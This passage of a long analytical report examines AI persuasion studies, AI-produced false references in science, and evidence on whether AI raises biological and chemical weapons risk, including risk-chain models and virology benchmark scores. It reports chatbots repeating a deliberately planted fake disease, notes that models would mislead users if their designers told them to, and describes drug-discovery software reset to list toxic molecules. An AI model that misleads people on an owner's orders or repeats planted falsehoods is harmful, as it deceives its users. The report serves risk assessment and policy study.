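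People may also be more careful in public than in private. In the last of the four conspiracy experiments, participants wrote a social media post before and after the conversation and said how likely they would be to share it. Debunking cut the proportion who would post in favor of the theory by 24 percentage points. Promoting the theory raised that proportion by less than 9 points with any model, even though private belief had risen a great deal. But the posts were hypothetical, and the experiments measured opinions rather than votes.

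The UK AI Security Institute's *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?* examined ordinary use, where people ask a chatbot questions and nobody has told it to persuade them. Its survey around the 2024 British election found that 13 percent of eligible voters had used a chatbot for information relevant to their choice. In randomized trials with 2,858 people, those who researched political issues with a chatbot learned about as much as those who used a search engine, and their belief in false claims fell. The results held when the institute told the chatbots to be more persuasive. The sessions were short and the models are now old, but unlike a count of wrong answers, the trials measured what people ended up believing.

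A chatbot's owner who wanted to spread propaganda would already have an audience, because users come to the chatbot with questions. Costello and colleagues warn that most of the models they tested would mislead people if their designers told them to, and would probably succeed. Smaller groups could build a persuasive model too. Hackenburg and colleagues took an open-weight model small enough to run on a laptop and had it choose the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies at each turn. This raised its persuasive effect from about 6 points to 9, which matched the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

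## False science produced with AI

By one estimate, papers from 2025 in four large online collections contain almost 147,000 references to works that do not exist. That is a small share of all references, but it has grown quickly since mid-2024. Journals have also published many more formulaic papers of doubtful value. AI's contribution to those is harder to determine, because companies were selling fake research years before ChatGPT. Most biomedical papers now show signs of AI editing, but this does not make them false.

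### Counting AI-edited papers

Software that tries to identify AI-written text is often wrong about individual papers. Researchers can better estimate how much of a large collection was written with AI, because LLMs overuse certain words. *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (Kobak, González-Márquez et al., 2025) compares how often words appeared in 15.1 million abstracts with the frequency expected from earlier years, as studies of the COVID-19 pandemic did with deaths. In 2024, "delves" appeared in 28 times as many abstracts as expected. Almost all the words that became unusually common that year were matters of style, whereas those that did so during the pandemic, such as "lockdown", described its subject matter.

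An LLM-edited abstract may not contain any particular word, so the researchers counted abstracts with at least one word from a list. The share was 13.4 percentage points higher than expected for a list of ten common words, including "crucial" and "notably", and 13.6 points higher for a separate list of 291 rarer words. They concluded that authors had used LLMs on at least 13.5 percent of 2024 abstracts. The true share was probably higher, because some edited abstracts contain none of the words and others would have contained one anyway.

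*Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak, 2026) corrects for the second of these problems. For example, judging by earlier years, about 330 of every 1,000 abstracts from December 2025 should have contained the word "these", but 500 did. The simple method counts only the extra 170. But about a third of the abstracts edited with LLMs would have contained "these" anyway, so authors must have used LLMs on at least 250 or so to add the word to 170. By analysing many such words in the full text of papers, the researchers estimated that 89 percent of the papers from December 2025 showed signs of AI-assisted writing.

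This estimate assumes people's own vocabulary would have followed its earlier trend. Some writers may have picked up "delves" from reading AI text, while others now avoid it. Still, the estimate roughly fits a mid-2025 survey by the publisher Wiley, in which more than 70 percent of researchers said they used LLMs to help write.

This count includes sound studies in which an LLM corrected the English, and it leaves out fraudulent papers written without AI. Language help seems to explain much of the use. The estimate for 2025 was 72 percent in countries where most people are not native English speakers, and 37 percent in those where most are. Authors also used LLMs less to describe their methods than to discuss their results.

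### Invented references

Researchers can count invented references at scale because a cited work either exists or does not. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked the titles of 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. The papers came from three collections of preprints, which researchers post before peer review, and from PubMed Central, which holds published biomedical papers. Some real titles never match a database because of formatting errors or obscure sources, so the team counted only the increase in unmatched titles over the rate before LLMs. By August 2025, this increase was 1.9 percent of references in SSRN, which covers social science, law and the humanities, and 0.2 to 0.4 percent in the other three collections. The estimate of 146,932 invented references for 2025 assumes that these trends lasted to the end of the year.

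Most of the growth came from papers in which only a few references were unmatched. This suggests that ordinary authors accept some of the references a chatbot gives them without looking them up. Journals often fail to catch the invented ones. When the researchers compared 2,241 biology preprints with their published versions, 85.3 percent of the invented references were still there.

A second audit, which Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues published in *The Lancet* in May 2026, found a similar rise but far fewer cases. One biomedical paper in 2,828 contained an invented reference in 2023, one in 458 in 2025, and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026). Topaz's team found 4,046 invented references in just over three years of papers, while Zhao and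 colleagues estimated twice as many for PubMed Central in August 2025 alone.

Much of this gap probably comes from differences in method. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) compares the two methods. Topaz's team checked only references with an identification number, and counted one as invented only if the number did not match the cited work and the title was missing from the major databases. *Practical Neurology* notes that the team did not estimate how many cases it missed. The other audit could overcount, because anything else that made titles harder to match after 2022 would look like hallucination.

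Faulty checking can greatly inflate counts of invented citations. In January 2026 Kemal İlter, a researcher in Turkey, reported that 17 percent of the citations in 50 survey papers about LLMs could not be traced. İlter withdrew that figure in November, in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026), because the software had garbled citations while reading them from PDF files. A new check of the papers' source files found 13 invented references out of 9,012, or 0.14 percent, with 11 of them in two papers. Most of the 13 mixed details of real works with invented ones. Two carried the correct identification number of the paper they distorted, so a check of the number alone would have missed them.

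That sample is small, but it suggests that the true rate is between those found by the two big audits. İlter's rate is lower than the 0.39 percent that Zhao and colleagues estimated for similar preprints, but more than 30 times the *Lancet* audit's rate of about 0.004 percent of the references checked.

Papers by AI researchers also contain invented references. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) found them in nearly 300 papers from three conferences on language technology in 2024 and 2025, half of them from the most recent meeting. Badalova and Mayr report that in 2026 the organizers of one of these conferences, ACL, found citations to nonexistent work in more than 100 papers they had already accepted. Confirmed cases at a leading conference on computing education rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026, though *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) still describes them as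 relatively rare.

An invented reference means that nobody read the work cited, but it does not prove that the paper's findings are wrong. Zhao and colleagues think it is more common for papers to cite real references that do not support their claims, a problem that no database lookup can detect.

### Fabricated and formulaic papers

Some papers are doubtful as a whole. Haider, Söderström and colleagues (2024), in *GPT-fabricated scientific papers on Google Scholar*, searched for phrases that chatbots use about themselves, such as "as of my last knowledge update". They identified an early batch of 139 suspect papers, more than half on subjects such as health, the environment and computing, according to PYMNTS's *AI-Generated Junk Science Research a Growing Problem, Experts Say*. Gizmodo reported that about two-thirds involved undisclosed AI use. The search could catch only authors who had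 neglected to delete such phrases.

Formulaic papers are harder to classify because their data are real. *Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries* (Suchak, Aliu and colleagues, 2025) examined 341 papers based on NHANES, a public survey of Americans' health with hundreds of variables. Each paper linked a single factor, such as vitamin D, to a health condition. Journals published about four of these papers a year from 2014 to 2021, then 33 in 2022, 82 in 2023, and 190 in 2024 by October 9.

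Mass production of this kind leads to false findings. By the usual standard, a factor with no effect has a one-in-twenty chance of looking significant, so researchers who test 100 irrelevant factors should expect about five false discoveries. Statisticians correct for this by demanding stronger evidence when there are many tests. When Suchak and colleagues applied such a correction to 28 papers on depression, only 13 of the findings remained significant. The other 15 may be true, but the evidence for them is weak. Researchers can also pick the years of data that give the result they want. Of 14 papers on one measure of inflammation, 10 used only some of the years available.

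AI's role in this surge is an inference. Free software for downloading and analyzing NHANES data would also have sped up the work, and the count had already jumped in 2022, mostly before ChatGPT came out. The later growth is more consistent with chatbot use. According to *Dramatic increases in redundant publications in the Generative AI era*, the number of NHANES papers that covered the same factor and condition as another paper rose from 12 in 2022 to 198 in 2024, while the total number of NHANES papers only doubled.

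### An invented disease in a medical journal

In early 2024, Almira Osmanovic Thunström, who does medical research at Sweden's University of Gothenburg, and several colleagues invented an eye condition called bixonimania to see whether LLMs would repeat it. They published two blog posts and two preprints about it, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*. The hoax was obvious to anyone who read them. The lead author's name translates as "lying loser", the acknowledgments thanked colleagues on the Starship Enterprise, and at least one of the preprints said it was entirely made up.

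By April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot was describing bixonimania as "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini attributed it to blue light. Some questions named the disease, but others mentioned only discolored eyelids and blue light. Osmanovic Thunström said in Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably* that chatbots suggested it only after ruling out more likely explanations.

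Three dermatologists in India then cited one of the preprints in *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact*, a study of patients with dark skin around the eyes. They described bixonimania as "an emerging form" of that condition. The journal, *Cureus*, retracted the paper in March 2026. Its notice, *Retraction* (2026), identifies three irrelevant references, including one to a "fictitious disease", and records that the dermatologists disagreed with the retraction. Osmanovic Thunström says the mention in a peer-reviewed journal made the disease more credible to chatbots, but she gave no measurements. The notice does not say whether the dermatologists had used AI, and one planted hoax cannot show how often fabricated research is cited.

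Meaningless phrases also spread by accident. One of them, "vegetative electron microscopy", may have come from a bad scan of a two-column article from 1959. Retraction Watch (2025) reported that a chemist had noticed it in published papers by November 2022. AI models have since learned the phrase, and *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers* (Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri, 2025) calls it a "digital fossil" that is nearly impossible to remove.

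In 2025, the US government's "Make America Healthy Again" report on children's health cited more than 500 studies, seven of which appear never to have existed, according to CBS News' *RFK Jr.'s "MAHA" report contained nonexistent studies*. The White House blamed "formatting issues" and replaced all seven within hours, five of them with completely different references, NOTUS reported. The nonexistent studies do not by themselves prove that someone used a chatbot, because people can invent references too.

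### Paper mills and automated checks

Paper mills are businesses that sell fabricated or low-quality papers to researchers who need publications. They were already a serious problem in 2021, when the editors of one journal described the growing number of paper-mill submissions in *A new chapter for a better Bioscience Reports*. Paper-mill articles have influenced official decisions even without the use of chatbots. *Citation Contamination by Paper Mill Articles in Systematic Reviews* identified 17 reviews of medical evidence that each cited such articles at least three times. The US government cited one of these reviews in a January 2023 rule that added uterine cancer to the list of illnesses related to the World Trade Center attacks. The rule may still be right, since a review can reach a sound conclusion despite some bad sources.

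AI can also help catch bad science. Topaz's team used it to separate invented references from badly formatted ones, and İlter used Claude to help judge doubtful cases. Federico Bianchi and colleagues looked beyond references, using an LLM to count errors in published AI papers. But an LLM can be a poor judge. *GhostCite* (2026) found that models correctly judged whether citations were valid only 38 percent of the time on average, which is worse than guessing.

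Tools that look references up in databases do better, though they raise many false alarms. Badalova and Mayr tried five of them on 104 references, 33 of which had problems such as a wrong author or a title that does not exist:

| Tool | Problem references caught (of 33) | Sound references wrongly flagged (of 71) |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
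| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

If one reference in 370 is invented, as Zhao and colleagues estimate for PubMed Central, RefChecker would raise about 190 false alarms for each invented reference it caught. The test covered only three documents, so the tool may do much better on ordinary papers, but an editor would still have to check its results by hand.

### Whether better models will help

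Unlike dangerous scientific help, false science does harm by being wrong, so more accurate models should reduce the harm, and there are some signs that they can. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a 2023 study in which GPT-3.5 invented 55 percent of its references and GPT-4 invented 18 percent. The choice of model still matters a great deal, since the 13 models in *GhostCite* invented between 14 and 95 percent of theirs.

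In published work, however, invented references kept increasing through 2025 while models improved. Wider use can outweigh better accuracy. If a model's error rate halves but researchers take three times as many references from it, the number of invented references still rises by half. Better accuracy also does little to prevent deliberate fraud. A paper mill could use a better model to write a fake study in which every reference is real, and none of these audits would detect it.

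## The argument from scientific skill to dangerous use

The argument behind Amodei's forecast about dangerous science has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Few people could carry out certain acts of mass harm, partly because these acts require expertise.
2. AI models increasingly supply expertise.
3. Some people who lack the expertise want to cause such harm.
4. So, unless something else stops them, more people will be able to cause it.

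Critics have challenged all three premises. Each seems true in a weak form, but the size of the danger depends on how much a person can learn from written advice and how hard the other obstacles are to overcome.

### Whether expertise is the obstacle

A would-be attacker also needs materials, equipment, time and secrecy, and AI may do little to help with those. In *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology*, Montague (2023) argues that by far the largest obstacle is finding out whether a newly engineered organism would spread by itself, as it would have to do to cause a global catastrophe. Nobody can predict this from the organism's design, because it depends mostly on its environment. Finding out would take slow and expensive testing, which Montague thinks is at least tens of thousands of times harder than the earlier steps. Even a superintelligent AI could not calculate the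 answer without the test data. If this is right, only organizations with large resources could succeed, with or without AI.

However, Montague does not measure this difficulty, and the argument covers only new organisms. Montague expects doctors and governments to cope much better with a disease they already know, but an outbreak they eventually contain could still kill many people.

Some people who doubt the danger also support the premise. In 2024, four researchers wrote in *Apathy and hyperbole cloud the real risks of AI bioweapons*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, that skill in handling dangerous organisms is a greater barrier than getting hold of them. But the more that skill matters, the more important it is whether AI can supply it.

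### Whether models supply it

Skeptics say that LLMs mostly repeat what is already on the internet. In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) reviewed the public evidence and found it thin and often speculative. Three of the tests they found compared LLMs with the internet alone, and none reported a statistically significant advantage for the LLMs. They also complained that researchers had studied access to information without showing how it affects the later stages of an attack. They concluded that models at the time posed no immediate risk, but that it would be irresponsible to dismiss the possibility for future ones.

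This was a fair criticism in 2024, but the tests were small and soon out of date. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) describes a 2025 meeting where one participant pointed out that the research then shaping policy was published in 2024 and used models from 2022.

Skeptics also say a model can supply information but not skill. That objection has held up better and is the subject of the tacit-knowledge dispute below.

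### Whether anyone wants to do it

Jefferson, Lentzos and Marris (2014), in *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity*, list the idea that terrorists want biological weapons for mass-casualty attacks among five "myths", by which they mean misleading assumptions rather than plain falsehoods. Biological attacks have been extremely rare, and those by terrorists and cults have been basic. The Stanford bioengineer Drew Endy, in the Combating Terrorism Center's *A View from the CT Foxhole*, counts the cultural taboo against such weapons as a separate obstacle. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Amodei acknowledges evidence that many terrorists are relatively well educated. This suggests that more than ignorance has held them back.

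But attacks may also be rare because they are difficult. The essay *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II* takes this view and argues that many people and groups would want to cause a catastrophe if the technology were widely available. The historical record cannot settle the question, because it would look much the same whether nobody wanted to attack or those who did saw no way to succeed. Amodei answers that most individual attackers are disturbed people who behave unpredictably, and that the unskilled ones might gain the most from AI. The premise also requires very few such people, since one person with the motive and the means could be enough.

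### Multiplying the steps

An attacker has to complete a series of steps, and failure at any of them ends the attempt. Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, call this a risk chain. The chance of completing it is the product of the chances of success at each step.

Suppose there are five steps, with invented chances of 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5. The chance of completing all five is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.006, or 6 in 1,000. Different kinds of help would change it as follows:

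| Help | Chance at each step | Chance of completing all five |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.5 | 0.006 |
| Doubles one step | 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 | 0.012 |
| Raises every step by half | 0.75, 0.6, 0.45, 0.3, 0.75 | about 0.046 |
| Makes the hardest step certain | 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 1, 0.5 | 0.03 |
| Makes every step certain except the hardest | 1, 1, 1, 0.2, 1 | 0.2 |

Doubling the chance of success at one step doubles the overall chance, but raising it by half at each of five steps multiplies the overall chance by about 7.6. A tool that helps a little at every step can therefore matter more than one that helps a lot at only one. Researchers who test each step separately could easily miss this, because the improvement at any one step may be too small to detect.

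The overall chance of success can't be higher than the chance of completing the hardest step, or bottleneck. In the example, someone with perfect help at every other step would still fail four times out of five. If the chance at the hardest step were one in 100,000, the overall chance could be no higher, even with perfect help elsewhere. This is why Montague's objection would be so powerful if it applied to every kind of attack.

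The multiplication is valid only if each figure is the chance for someone who has already completed the earlier steps. People who are good at one step tend to be good at the others, so multiplying averages for the whole population can give too low a result. If one person in ten could do all five steps and nobody else could do any, the average chance at each step would be 0.1. Multiplying those averages gives one in 100,000, although one in ten could finish.

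Sandberg and Nelson used their model to work out who the most likely culprit would be. They assumed that a few actors have far more power than the rest, and that power raises the chance of success at each step. If there are many steps, the culprit is probably powerful, even though there are far more weak actors. As the number of steps falls, a weak culprit quickly becomes more likely than a powerful one. AI that removed a step could therefore change who poses the greatest threat.

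Walsh (2024), in *Towards Risk Analysis of the Impact of AI*, applied a risk chain to data from an OpenAI trial in which 100 people answered questions about five stages of a biological attack. Half used only the internet, and half also used a chatbot. Walsh treated experts' ratings of the answers as chances of success and multiplied them in 10,000 simulated attempts. For an imaginary attack that would kill 100,000 people if it worked, the expected number of deaths was 500 without the chatbot and 1,700 with it. An improvement of about 28 percent at each stage would produce this difference. But OpenAI had found no statistically significant difference between the groups, so chance may explain much of the increase, and people who write a good plan may not be able to carry it out.

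Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report for the research organization GovAI, extended the chain to include intent. It estimates the risk that a lone attacker or a very small group will start an epidemic with a virus made in a laboratory. The main assumptions are about who could make one, and who would try:

| | Laboratory biologists with PhDs | People with science or engineering degrees |
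|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 150,000 | 20 million |
| Share able to make a virus, now | 20% | 1% |
| Share able to make a virus, with a future AI coach | 40% | 11% |
| Would try in a given year, now | 3 in 10 million | 3 in 100 million |
| Would try in a given year, with a future AI coach | 3 in 10 million | 6 in 100 million |

Righetti also included 200 million less qualified people, the chance that someone stops the attacker, and the chance that an epidemic takes hold. The estimated risk of such an epidemic rose from 0.15 percent to about 1 percent a year, assuming no new safeguards. Most of the increase came from people with ordinary science degrees, because there are so many of them. Eleven reviewers, who were subject experts and skilled forecasters, gave lower median estimates of 0.1 and 0.6 percent.

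This is close to the whole-chain analysis that Peppin and colleagues asked for, but it rests largely on judgment. Righetti's plausible range for the risk with AI is 0.15 to 13 percent a year. The model is most useful for showing which assumptions matter. For example, if AI raised the share of science graduates able to make a virus by one percentage point instead of ten, most of the added risk would disappear.

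### Novices and experts, chatbots and design tools

AI could help a novice, meaning someone with little or no training in the field, do what experts can already do. It could also help an expert do something new. Sandbrink (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, connects these dangers with different kinds of AI. LLMs mainly spread existing knowledge to more people. Biological design tools, which are AI models trained on biological data such as protein or DNA sequences, can predict or design biological molecules. They mainly extend what skilled people can do. Sandbrink's scheme looks roughly like this:

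| | Without LLMs | With LLMs |
|---|---|---|
| Without design tools | A few people can cause large-scale harm | More people can cause it |
| With design tools | A few people can cause worse harm | More people can cause worse harm |

Design tools are already common and have many good uses. During the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers used some to predict how the virus would evolve and to speed up work on vaccines. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites a count of 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries, and almost as many came out in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years.

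These tools are harder to misuse than their number suggests. Peppin and colleagues note that they take skill to operate, that good biological data are scarce and expensive, and that someone still has to make and test whatever the tool designs. Walsh describes an AI method that improved a molecule almost 29 times as much as a traditional method did. But the researchers had spent more than a year developing the AI method, and the version that did best on one task did worst on a very similar one.

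The risk chain shows why help for experts deserves as much attention as help for novices. Suppose an expert has a 0.8 chance of success at each of five steps, or 0.33 overall. If AI raises the chance at each step to 0.9, the overall chance rises to 0.59, a gain of 26 percentage points. If a novice has a 0.1 chance at each step and AI doubles it, the overall chance rises from 0.00001 to 0.00032. The novice is then 32 times as likely to succeed, but the gain is only 0.03 percentage points. About 850 such novices would add as much risk as one such expert.

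These numbers are also invented, and real experts may be much less likely to want to cause harm. Still, "32 times as likely" can describe a negligible danger, and even a modest improvement for an expert can create a serious danger. In 2024 OpenAI judged that its o1 model could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat, but could not enable novices to create one, because novices would lack laboratory skills.

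LLMs and design tools may not stay separate. Sandbrink expects LLMs to make design tools easier to use and eventually to direct laboratory robots, which would give novices some of an expert's abilities.

### The tacit-knowledge dispute

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Kathleen Vogel have studied past weapons programs and argue that know-how is hard to transfer even between professionals. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* describes a Soviet attempt to produce an anthrax weapon at a plant in Kazakhstan. The staff had extensive instructions and samples but could not make the weapon until its designers came to work beside them. The effort took five years, partly because they had to adapt the instructions to local conditions.

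Civilian scientists have similar trouble. *Restricted Science* (Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Fye 2014) quotes a researcher who did a delicate experiment beside a more practiced colleague, using the same materials and, as far as the researcher could tell, the same movements. The colleague had about 2,000 successes to the researcher's 20. Vogel found that a scientist who had spent six years in a New York virus laboratory could not repeat his work in Belgium.

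Whether AI can help depends partly on the kind of tacit knowledge involved. Some of it is physical, such as a steady hand. Some consists of unwritten tips that a person could put into words. A third kind, which researchers call communal, arises when specialists work together. Sandbrink thinks AI assistants may do little about physical skill but could reduce the need for the other two. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley disagrees, arguing that communal knowledge belongs to a working team and tends to disappear when the team breaks up. An AI can only give a novice more instructions, and the novice may not be able to tell which are wrong.

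In October 2026, scientists at the biosecurity organization SecureBio replied in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that people rely too heavily on this barrier. Jia, Bostock, Mak and four co-authors rank laboratory skills by how long they take to learn. Basic manual techniques take days with supervision and weeks without it, while diagnosing an undocumented failure takes years. They accept that expert judgment is a real barrier for novices, but they say the simplest route to misuse requires only the basic skills. They cite the 131,500 biology degrees that Americans earned in 2022 and the 7,500 students who enter iGEM, a biological engineering contest, each year as evidence that ordinary people can learn those skills.

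Jefferson and colleagues had used the same contest to argue the opposite. They pointed out that iGEM teams get a lot of help from experienced faculty, and that students with biological training tend to do the daily laboratory work. One student gave up on laboratory work after a few weeks because there was not enough time to learn the basics and use them. Both sides may be right. Many people can learn these skills, but most of the people in SecureBio's figures had teachers, equipment and years of study. The figures are weaker evidence about someone working alone and in secret, and they do not show whether an AI could replace the teacher.

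The historical evidence may overstate the difficulty of a smaller attack, because the Soviet program was meant to produce reliable weapons in large quantities. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) warns that trusting in tacit knowledge as a barrier may create a false sense of security. One of its examples is a Norwegian extremist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb. That case shows that a determined individual can master difficult technical work, but it is only partial evidence about biology because chemicals, unlike organisms, do not mutate or die.

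The main disagreement is about whether a dangerous act requires expert judgment or only basic skills. Case studies of governments and students cannot settle that or measure what AI adds. To find out, researchers have to give novices an AI model and watch them work in a real laboratory.

### How better accuracy links the two stages

The errors that make chatbots unreliable sources of news have also made them unreliable for people who want to cause harm. In 2023 Sandbrink wrote that hallucinations might frustrate or mislead malicious users, but would probably disappear as developers improved their models. In 2024 an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists still listed errors among the limitations of LLMs.

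Novices should benefit most as those errors become rarer. An expert can recognize and correct many mistakes, but as Ben Ouagrham-Gormley notes, a non-expert cannot. False answers therefore protect the public mainly from the people with the least skill, whom Amodei expects to gain most from AI.

Small gains in accuracy also compound when a task requires several correct answers. The top accuracy on Artificial Analysis's benchmark rose from 57 to 79 percent. If an attacker needed five independent correct answers, that rise would increase the chance of getting all five from 6 to 31 percent, though the benchmark does not test laboratory advice.

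Teaching a model to answer "I don't know" reduces misinformation, but it also helps malicious users, because they can trust the model's remaining answers more and know when to look for another source.

Sandbrink also mentions less direct connections. False stories could confuse the response to an outbreak and the search for whoever caused it, and LLMs could help extremists recruit people or manipulate scientists. These are possibilities rather than documented cases, and Sandbrink does not develop them.

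Even a correct answer does not help much with a step that depends on manual skill or scarce equipment. The epidemiologist Katelyn Jetelina writes in Portside's *What AI Can and Cannot Do in Biosecurity* (2026) that it is still an open question how much of the barrier is knowledge and how much is skill, equipment and time.

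## Tests of what models know and can design in biology and chemistry

The best AI models of 2026 score more than twice as high as expert virologists on a difficult test of laboratory troubleshooting. Scientists have used AI to design working viruses that infect bacteria, and AI agents can operate some specialized biological design software. These results support Amodei's 2023 prediction that models would soon supply much more of the knowledge an attacker needs. They are weaker evidence about what anyone could do with that knowledge, because the tests mostly leave out hands-on work, long projects and confused users.

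### How researchers test hazardous knowledge

A good set of questions and answers about making weapons could help an attacker, so test writers keep their questions private or ask about related but safer subjects. The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which Jasper Götting and colleagues released in April 2025, covers laboratory methods useful for both beneficial and harmful virology but leaves out overtly hazardous material.

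Dozens of virologists with PhDs contributed to its 322 questions, some of which include images. A typical question describes an experiment that has gone wrong and lists several statements about the cause or the remedy. The writers tried to choose problems whose answers nobody could simply look up, including some that depend on tacit knowledge.

For comparison, Götting's team gave virologists questions from their own specialties and let them use the internet. The virologists scored 22.1 percent on average. This understates what they know, because a question counts as correct only if the person picks every true statement and no false ones. On a question with five statements, someone who judges each one correctly 75 percent of the time will get the whole question right only about 24 percent of the time. At 90 percent per statement, that rises to 59 percent, so a model can score more than twice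 as high as an expert without knowing twice as much.

Comparisons between models and experts also depend on who the experts are. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, uses two private tests with more than 280 open-ended questions each. Human experts scored 38 percent in biology and 48 percent in chemistry. The institute accepted both PhD holders and "equivalent professionals" as experts, though most comparisons describe them as PhD holders. The second group included people with at least four years in biosecurity policy, who may never have had to troubleshoot a failed experiment.

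Experts may also answer only part of a test. SecureBio, which runs VCT, has a harder test of rare knowledge, World Class Bio. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 outscored all but one of the experts who took it, and that expert had answered only two questions.

Some tests require longer answers. The UK institute asks models to write laboratory protocols, which are step-by-step instructions for an experiment, and AI judges grade them from 1 to 10. A score below 5 means that the protocol lacks something essential. Unlike most benchmarks, this one included a laboratory check, in which scientists tried some of the protocols to see whether the grades were valid.

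### Scores from 2022 to 2026

In 2025, Lennart Justen compared 27 models, released between November 2022 and April 2025, on eight biology benchmarks. The best score on VCT's text-only questions more than quadrupled over that period. Several models also matched or beat experts on other difficult tests. In November 2025, a study by Sunishchal Dev and colleagues for RAND, an American research organization, found that leading models approached or exceeded expert scores in molecular biology, genetics and cloning.

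The scores on the full VCT have kept rising:

| Who took the test | Score |
|---|---|
| Expert virologists, 2025 | 22.1% |
| OpenAI o3, 2025 | 43.8% |
| GPT-5.5, 2026 | 52.0% |
| Claude Opus 5, 2026 | 55% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, 2026 | 58% |
| Claude Mythos 5, 2026 | 59% |

The Claude scores come from the system card for Mythos 5.1, a safety report that Anthropic published with the model. Small differences in this table mean little. Anthropic recently updated the software it uses to run VCT. With the old version, Opus 5 scored 59 percent and Mythos 5 scored 56, the reverse of their order in the table.

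But the gap between the models and the experts is far too large for such details to explain. SecureBio found that GPT-5.5 was the second model, after Gemini 3.1 Pro, to outscore every virologist who had taken VCT. OpenAI's next model did even better overall, setting records on three of SecureBio's four knowledge tests in June 2026, according to the *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*.

In the UK institute's tests, a model first outscored the institute's experts on open-ended biology questions at the beginning of 2024, and on written troubleshooting questions in the middle of that year. By late 2025 the best models scored almost 90 percent higher than the experts on biology troubleshooting, which works out to a little over 80 percent against the experts' 44 percent. The models' performance in chemistry lagged behind biology on the general questions but was catching up quickly.

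This part of Amodei's forecast came true early, if anything. Within two years of his testimony, models were giving better advice in writing than specialists did. However, a model that scores near 60 percent on VCT is still unreliable for a task with many steps.

High scores have also made many of the tests less useful, because a question that every model answers correctly cannot separate stronger models from weaker ones. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, used a statistical method to estimate how hard each task is and how well it separates models, and found many tasks that every model got right. The recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks that the researchers think are relevant to real risks, so an average over all the questions could hide them.

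Refusals also make models harder to compare, because a model that declines to answer may still know the answer. Testers often switch off the filters or use a version without safety training, but some models refuse anyway. Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90 percent of the questions in a SecureBio test on dangerous viruses. It outscored GPT-5.5 on the questions it answered, but those may have been unusually easy.

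### A list of toxic molecules

AI can also propose things that do not yet exist. The best-known warning about this came from chemistry in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, and did not involve an LLM. Fabio Urbina and colleagues worked with software that a small American company used to search for new medicines. The software normally avoided molecules that it predicted would be toxic. For a conference on chemical and biological weapons, the researchers set it to favor them instead. In under six hours, it listed 40,000 molecules that met their criteria. The list included some known chemical weapons and new molecules that the software predicted would be even more toxic.

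The speed was alarming, but these were only predictions, and the researchers did not make any of the molecules. Some might be harmless, break down quickly or be impossible to make in practice. An attacker would still need to find out which ones worked, obtain controlled ingredients, make a usable quantity without being poisoned or caught, and deliver it to the victims. The list would help least with those steps. Attackers also already had candidates, since governments had developed highly toxic chemical weapons without AI.

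The experiment did show that a tool for avoiding harm needs little change to cause it. Software must recognize toxic molecules to avoid them, so the developers of a useful medical tool could not leave that knowledge out.

### Working viruses that infect bacteria

In 2025, Samuel King, Brian Hie and colleagues at the Arc Institute and Stanford University used AI to design complete genomes for bacteriophages, then tested the designs. Bacteriophages are viruses that infect only bacteria, and doctors hope to use them against infections that resist antibiotics. The team used Evo, a family of AI models that learn patterns in DNA much as an LLM learns patterns in text.

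The researchers started from a well-studied phage with a tiny genome of about 5,400 DNA letters. They made and tested roughly 300 of the AI's designs, and 16 produced working viruses. Some of these multiplied faster than the natural phage in competition tests. A mixture of the new viruses overcame bacteria that had become resistant to the natural phage.

This is much stronger evidence of design ability than Urbina's list, because the viruses worked. A genome's genes depend on one another, so a change that improves one can ruin the whole genome, yet some of the models' designs worked despite making many changes at once. But experts chose the starting virus, adapted the models to the task, filtered the designs and ran the experiments, and about 95 percent of the designs they tested failed.

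The result is hard to extend to viruses that infect people. Evo's developers had left viruses of humans, other animals and plants out of the training data, and many of those viruses have larger and more complicated genomes. Human viruses would also be harder to test. Researchers can quickly and safely see whether a phage kills bacteria in a dish, but no similar test shows whether a new virus would spread between people. The experiment therefore does not refute Montague's argument that testing is the main obstacle to a new pandemic organism, though it does weaken any claim that AI cannot design a working virus.

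### When agents operate the design tools

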